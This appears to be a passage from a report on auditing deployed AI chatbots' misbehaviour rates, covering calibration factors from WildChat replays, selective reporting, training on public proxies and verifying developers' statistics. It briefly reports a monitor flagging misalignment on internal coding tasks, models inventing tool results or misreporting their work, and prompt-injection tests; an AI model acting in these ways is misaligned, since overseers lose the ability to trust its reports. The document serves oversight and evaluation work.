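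The formula divides by zero when either sample contains no cases. Adding half a case to each count, as OpenAI does for its rates, gives a rough answer. GPT-5.4's production rate for extremism was 4.6 per 100,000, or about 32 cases if the sample was 700,000. If a WildChat sample of 100,000 had contained none, the ratio would be about 9, with an interval from 0.6 to 150. For categories with no cases in one sample, the counts are more informative than the ratio.

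OpenAI has published counts for its simulation of Astra on internal coding tasks. Across the same 54,218 tasks, its monitor flagged more severe misalignment 34 times with Astra and 73 times with GPT-5.6 Sol. From these counts, readers can work out that Sol's rate was about 2.1 times Astra's, with an interval of roughly 1.4 to 3.2. The exact interval depends on how many tasks were flagged for both models, which readers can't work out from the two totals.

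### Correcting a proxy rate

An auditor can use the ratio as a *calibration factor*, multiplying a proxy rate by it to estimate the production rate. The factor becomes useful when the auditor applies it to the developer's next model. For the model on which the developer measured it, multiplying just gives back the production rate the developer already knew.

Suppose an auditor replays WildChat through new models from developers A and B and finds unwanted behavior at rates of 20 and 30 per 100,000. If A's published correction factor is 2 and B's is 1, multiplying by them gives corrected rates of 40 and 30, so B's model looks better even though A's had the lower rate on WildChat.

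If the auditor knows each factor only to within 2×, however, the new order isn't reliable either. Independent errors add as squares on a logarithmic scale, so the uncertainty in the comparison is

$$e^{\sqrt{(\ln 2)^2+(\ln 2)^2}}=e^{\sqrt{2}\,\ln 2}\approx 2.7.$$

The corrected rates differ by a factor of only 1.33. A's true rate could be anywhere from half of B's to about three and a half times as high, so the auditor should not rank them. To tell rates this close apart, the auditor would need to know each developer's correction factor to within about 1.23×. That takes around 186 cases in both the proxy and production samples for each developer. At A's rate of 20 per 100,000, finding 186 cases would take 930,000 replays, or most of WildChat. The auditor would need fewer cases if WildChat distorted both developers' rates in the same way, because those errors would cancel.

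### Why a factor needs retesting at each release

Applying an old factor to a new model assumes that the factor hasn't changed. OpenAI hasn't published the counts needed to check this for WildChat, but its private simulations allow a similar check. Dividing each realised production rate by the rate that the simulation forecast gives the factor that would have corrected the forecast. A value of 2 means that the simulation predicted half the true rate. These are some of the results, calculated from the paper's rounded rates:

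| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Hate | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Sexual content | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.4 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Self-harm | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.7 |

Harassment is the only category in the table with a steady factor. Correcting GPT-5.4's harassment forecast with GPT-5.2's factor would have reduced the error from 1.7× to 1.1×. For violent wrongdoing, the uncorrected forecast of 15.9 per 100,000 was exactly right, and the correction would have raised it to 64.

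Williams and colleagues give forecasts for all three models in nine categories. The correction would have made GPT-5.4's forecasts worse in eight of them. The geometric mean error would have risen from 1.5× to 2.5×. Correcting GPT-5.2's forecasts with GPT-5.1's factors would have improved them in three categories and worsened them in six.

WildChat's factors might be steadier because its prefixes stay the same from one release to the next, while OpenAI's private prefixes change. Small counts also cause some of the variation in the table. Still, a factor from one release is a weak basis for correcting the next release's estimate, and an auditor who applies one should also publish the uncorrected rate.

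A factor is likely to change, because a new model may come with new tools that attract different users, or the developer may alter the system prompt. Rates also vary from week to week within a deployment, so two measurements of the same model can differ. A developer would need to measure the factor again after every release, preferably over several weeks, and publish the weekly counts. Even then, the latest factor would always come from a model that people had already used.

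### Publishing past rates alone

GPT-5.2's production rates forecast GPT-5.4's about as well as simulation did, so a developer could help outsiders a good deal by publishing only its past rates. It wouldn't have to replay WildChat or calculate any ratios. This is an inference from OpenAI's results, not a recommendation OpenAI makes.

OpenAI has already published some of this. The GPT-5.4 card has a table of GPT-5.2's rates for 11 kinds of disallowed content beside the forecasts for GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.5 card shows the corresponding results in a chart and gives only one forecast in the text, about 0.056% for harassment. A table with counts would be more useful to an auditor and would take little extra work.

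Auditors could also combine past rates with their own replays. If the old model is still available through the API, an auditor can run the same prefixes and grader on the old model and the new one. Let $P_{\text{old}}$ be the published production rate, and let $W_{\text{old}}$ and $W_{\text{new}}$ be the auditor's rates on WildChat. The estimate for the new model is then

$$P_{\text{new}}\approx P_{\text{old}}\times\frac{W_{\text{new}}}{W_{\text{old}}}.$$

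With a published rate of 40 and WildChat rates of 20 and 30, the estimate is 60 per 100,000. This is the calibration method, except that the auditor has calculated the factor. The auditor's grader doesn't have to match the developer's, because a constant difference between the two cancels out. But the estimate still assumes that the factor is stable, so the auditor should compare the estimate with the old rate of 40. A large gap would be a reason to ask the developer for more evidence.

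Past failure rates miss new kinds of failure. They also won't support a standardised comparison between developers unless each developer breaks them down by kind of conversation.

### Selective reporting

A developer that publishes voluntarily can choose the categories, dates and public dataset that make it look best. The choice of dates alone could lower a reported rate. As an invented example, suppose a rate typically varies by a factor of 1.5 between fortnights. A developer that measured four fortnights and published only the lowest would report, on average, about a third less than the typical rate.

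Preregistration, which OpenAI used for its GPT-5.4 forecasts, reduces this freedom. Other developers could adopt OpenAI's measurement window, from 7 to 21 days after release, for every model and commit in advance to publishing whatever they find, which would make a missing report easy to notice.

A registration can't prove that nobody looked at the data first, because developers monitor their products constantly. Using the same categories and dates for every release is probably the better protection, since it leaves the developer fewer choices.

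The other safeguards considered here (shared graders, held-back prefixes and spot checks by auditors) are inferences from the weaknesses in the evidence. OpenAI's papers don't propose them as conditions for publishing.

### Different definitions of misbehaviour

Developers disagree about what their models should refuse, so one company's categories may not suit another's models. Each developer could therefore publish two rates for each category, one from its own grader and one from a shared grader. The first would show how well a model follows its developer's policy, and the second would allow comparisons between developers. It would be sensible to start with the category of lying about tools, because no developer's policy permits a model to invent a search result, whereas developers will find it harder to agree about violent fiction.

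A shared grader can still be wrong in ways that affect one model more than another. When GPT-5.5 scored worse than GPT-5.4 on challenging prompts about hate, OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. The developer should therefore also publish the grader's error rates, as OpenAI has done for the monitor it uses on internal coding sessions. That monitor caught 97.6% of severe cases in a set of 21 transcripts, each tested ten times, but only 69% in a set of 63 borderline ones. A single accuracy score can therefore hide a lot of disagreement about which cases should be flagged.

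WildChat has an advantage here because its conversations are already public. A developer could release its graders' labels for all 100,000 replays, along with the new answers, and let outsiders apply their own definitions. It would need to restrict access to dangerous answers. For the prompts, it could publish only the conversations' identifiers and let researchers fetch the text from WildChat. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people write stories with chatbots, releases its data this way. The paper notes that WildChat's creators redact data when users ask them to, so fetching the prompts from the official source would respect later redactions.

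### Commercial harm to candid developers

The first company to publish its failure rates would give rivals and journalists a figure that no other company had to disclose about itself. A statement such as "Our chatbot misreports its work in one of every 386 answers" would make the company look bad even if every competitor did worse. A developer might reasonably wait for others to publish first, and no rates will be published if every developer does the same.

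Publishing only the calibration factor would still reveal roughly what the production rate is, because anyone could replay WildChat through the model and multiply the resulting rate by the factor. Developers that want to keep their production rates secret therefore can't give outsiders an accurate correction.

It would be fairer for developers to publish at the same time. Several could give their results to a neutral organisation, which would release them together in one format, or a regulator could require the figures from everyone. OpenAI's record suggests that developers can publish some unfavourable results even without such an arrangement. When it released GPT-5.5, it reported that the model was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories on internal coding tasks. But that result came from employees' use of the model, and nearly all the problems were minor. It would be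 much harder for a developer to be the first to publish a high rate of dangerous medical advice to paying customers.

### Training on the public proxy

If auditors rely on WildChat, developers will have a reason to make their models behave well on it. People already use it as training data. For example, Feuer and Hegde included 246,750 conversations built from WildChat's prompts in a mixture for fine-tuning language models. A developer could do something similar without intending to influence an audit.

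Training on a test changes what its score means, though the test may still be useful. OpenAI's two prompt-injection tests for GPT-5.4 check whether instructions hidden in a tool's output can mislead the model. OpenAI says the tests came from the same data as the model's training data, and warns that the scores therefore don't represent the model's ability to resist new attacks.

An outdated factor can mislead an auditor. Suppose a model's production rate is 40 per 100,000 and its WildChat rate is 20, so the factor, the ratio of the first to the second, is 2. The developer then trains the next model on WildChat prompts, and the WildChat rate falls to 5 while the production rate stays at 40. An auditor who applies the old factor will estimate a production rate of 10, a quarter of the true rate.

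To test for the effect of training on WildChat, an independent group could collect new conversations with users' consent and hold some of them back from publication. If an auditor found 20 cases in 100,000 held-back prefixes and 5 in 100,000 from WildChat, the ratio would be 4, with an interval of about 1.5 to 11, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the gap. The auditor would still have to rule out differences in age and subject between the two sets. Running an older model on both sets would help, because a difference in subject should affect both models, while training on WildChat would affect only the new one.

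A held-back set doesn't stay secret for long, because sending a prefix through a developer's API puts it on the developer's servers. The auditor would need either an enforceable promise that the developer won't keep the prefixes or train on them, or a steady supply of new ones. New conversations would also make the proxy more up to date, which is worth doing even if nobody trains on WildChat.

### Production figures that nobody can verify

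*The Garden of Forking Prompts* objects that outsiders can't verify the aggregate statistics companies publish. Detailed disclosure makes crude errors, such as the rate of 0.1 in 200,000 conversations, easier to notice, but a developer could still invent a consistent set of numbers.

Someone with access, such as an evaluator working inside the company, would have to check the figures. Reading a random sample of conversations wouldn't be enough. At a rate of 259 per 100,000, a sample of 1,000 answers should contain two or three cases, too few to tell whether the published rate is right or half the true rate.

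Checking the grader's labels would be more efficient. An auditor can estimate how many flagged answers are false alarms by reading a few hundred of them. Missed cases are much harder to find. Suppose the grader flagged 40 of 200,000 answers and missed another 40. The missed cases would make up about one in 5,000 of the unflagged answers, so the auditor would have to read about 15,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Another grader, prompted to flag anything remotely suspicious, could narrow the unflagged answers to a number that people can read.

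The auditor also needs to know that the developer drew the sample fairly. The developer could first commit to a list of eligible conversations by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list. The auditor would then choose random positions on the list. If the developer replaced an embarrassing conversation after learning the auditor's picks, the fingerprint would no longer match. The developer could still leave conversations off the list before committing to it. To detect that, the auditor could compare the length of the list with the developer's records of how many conversations it served on the dates the list covers.
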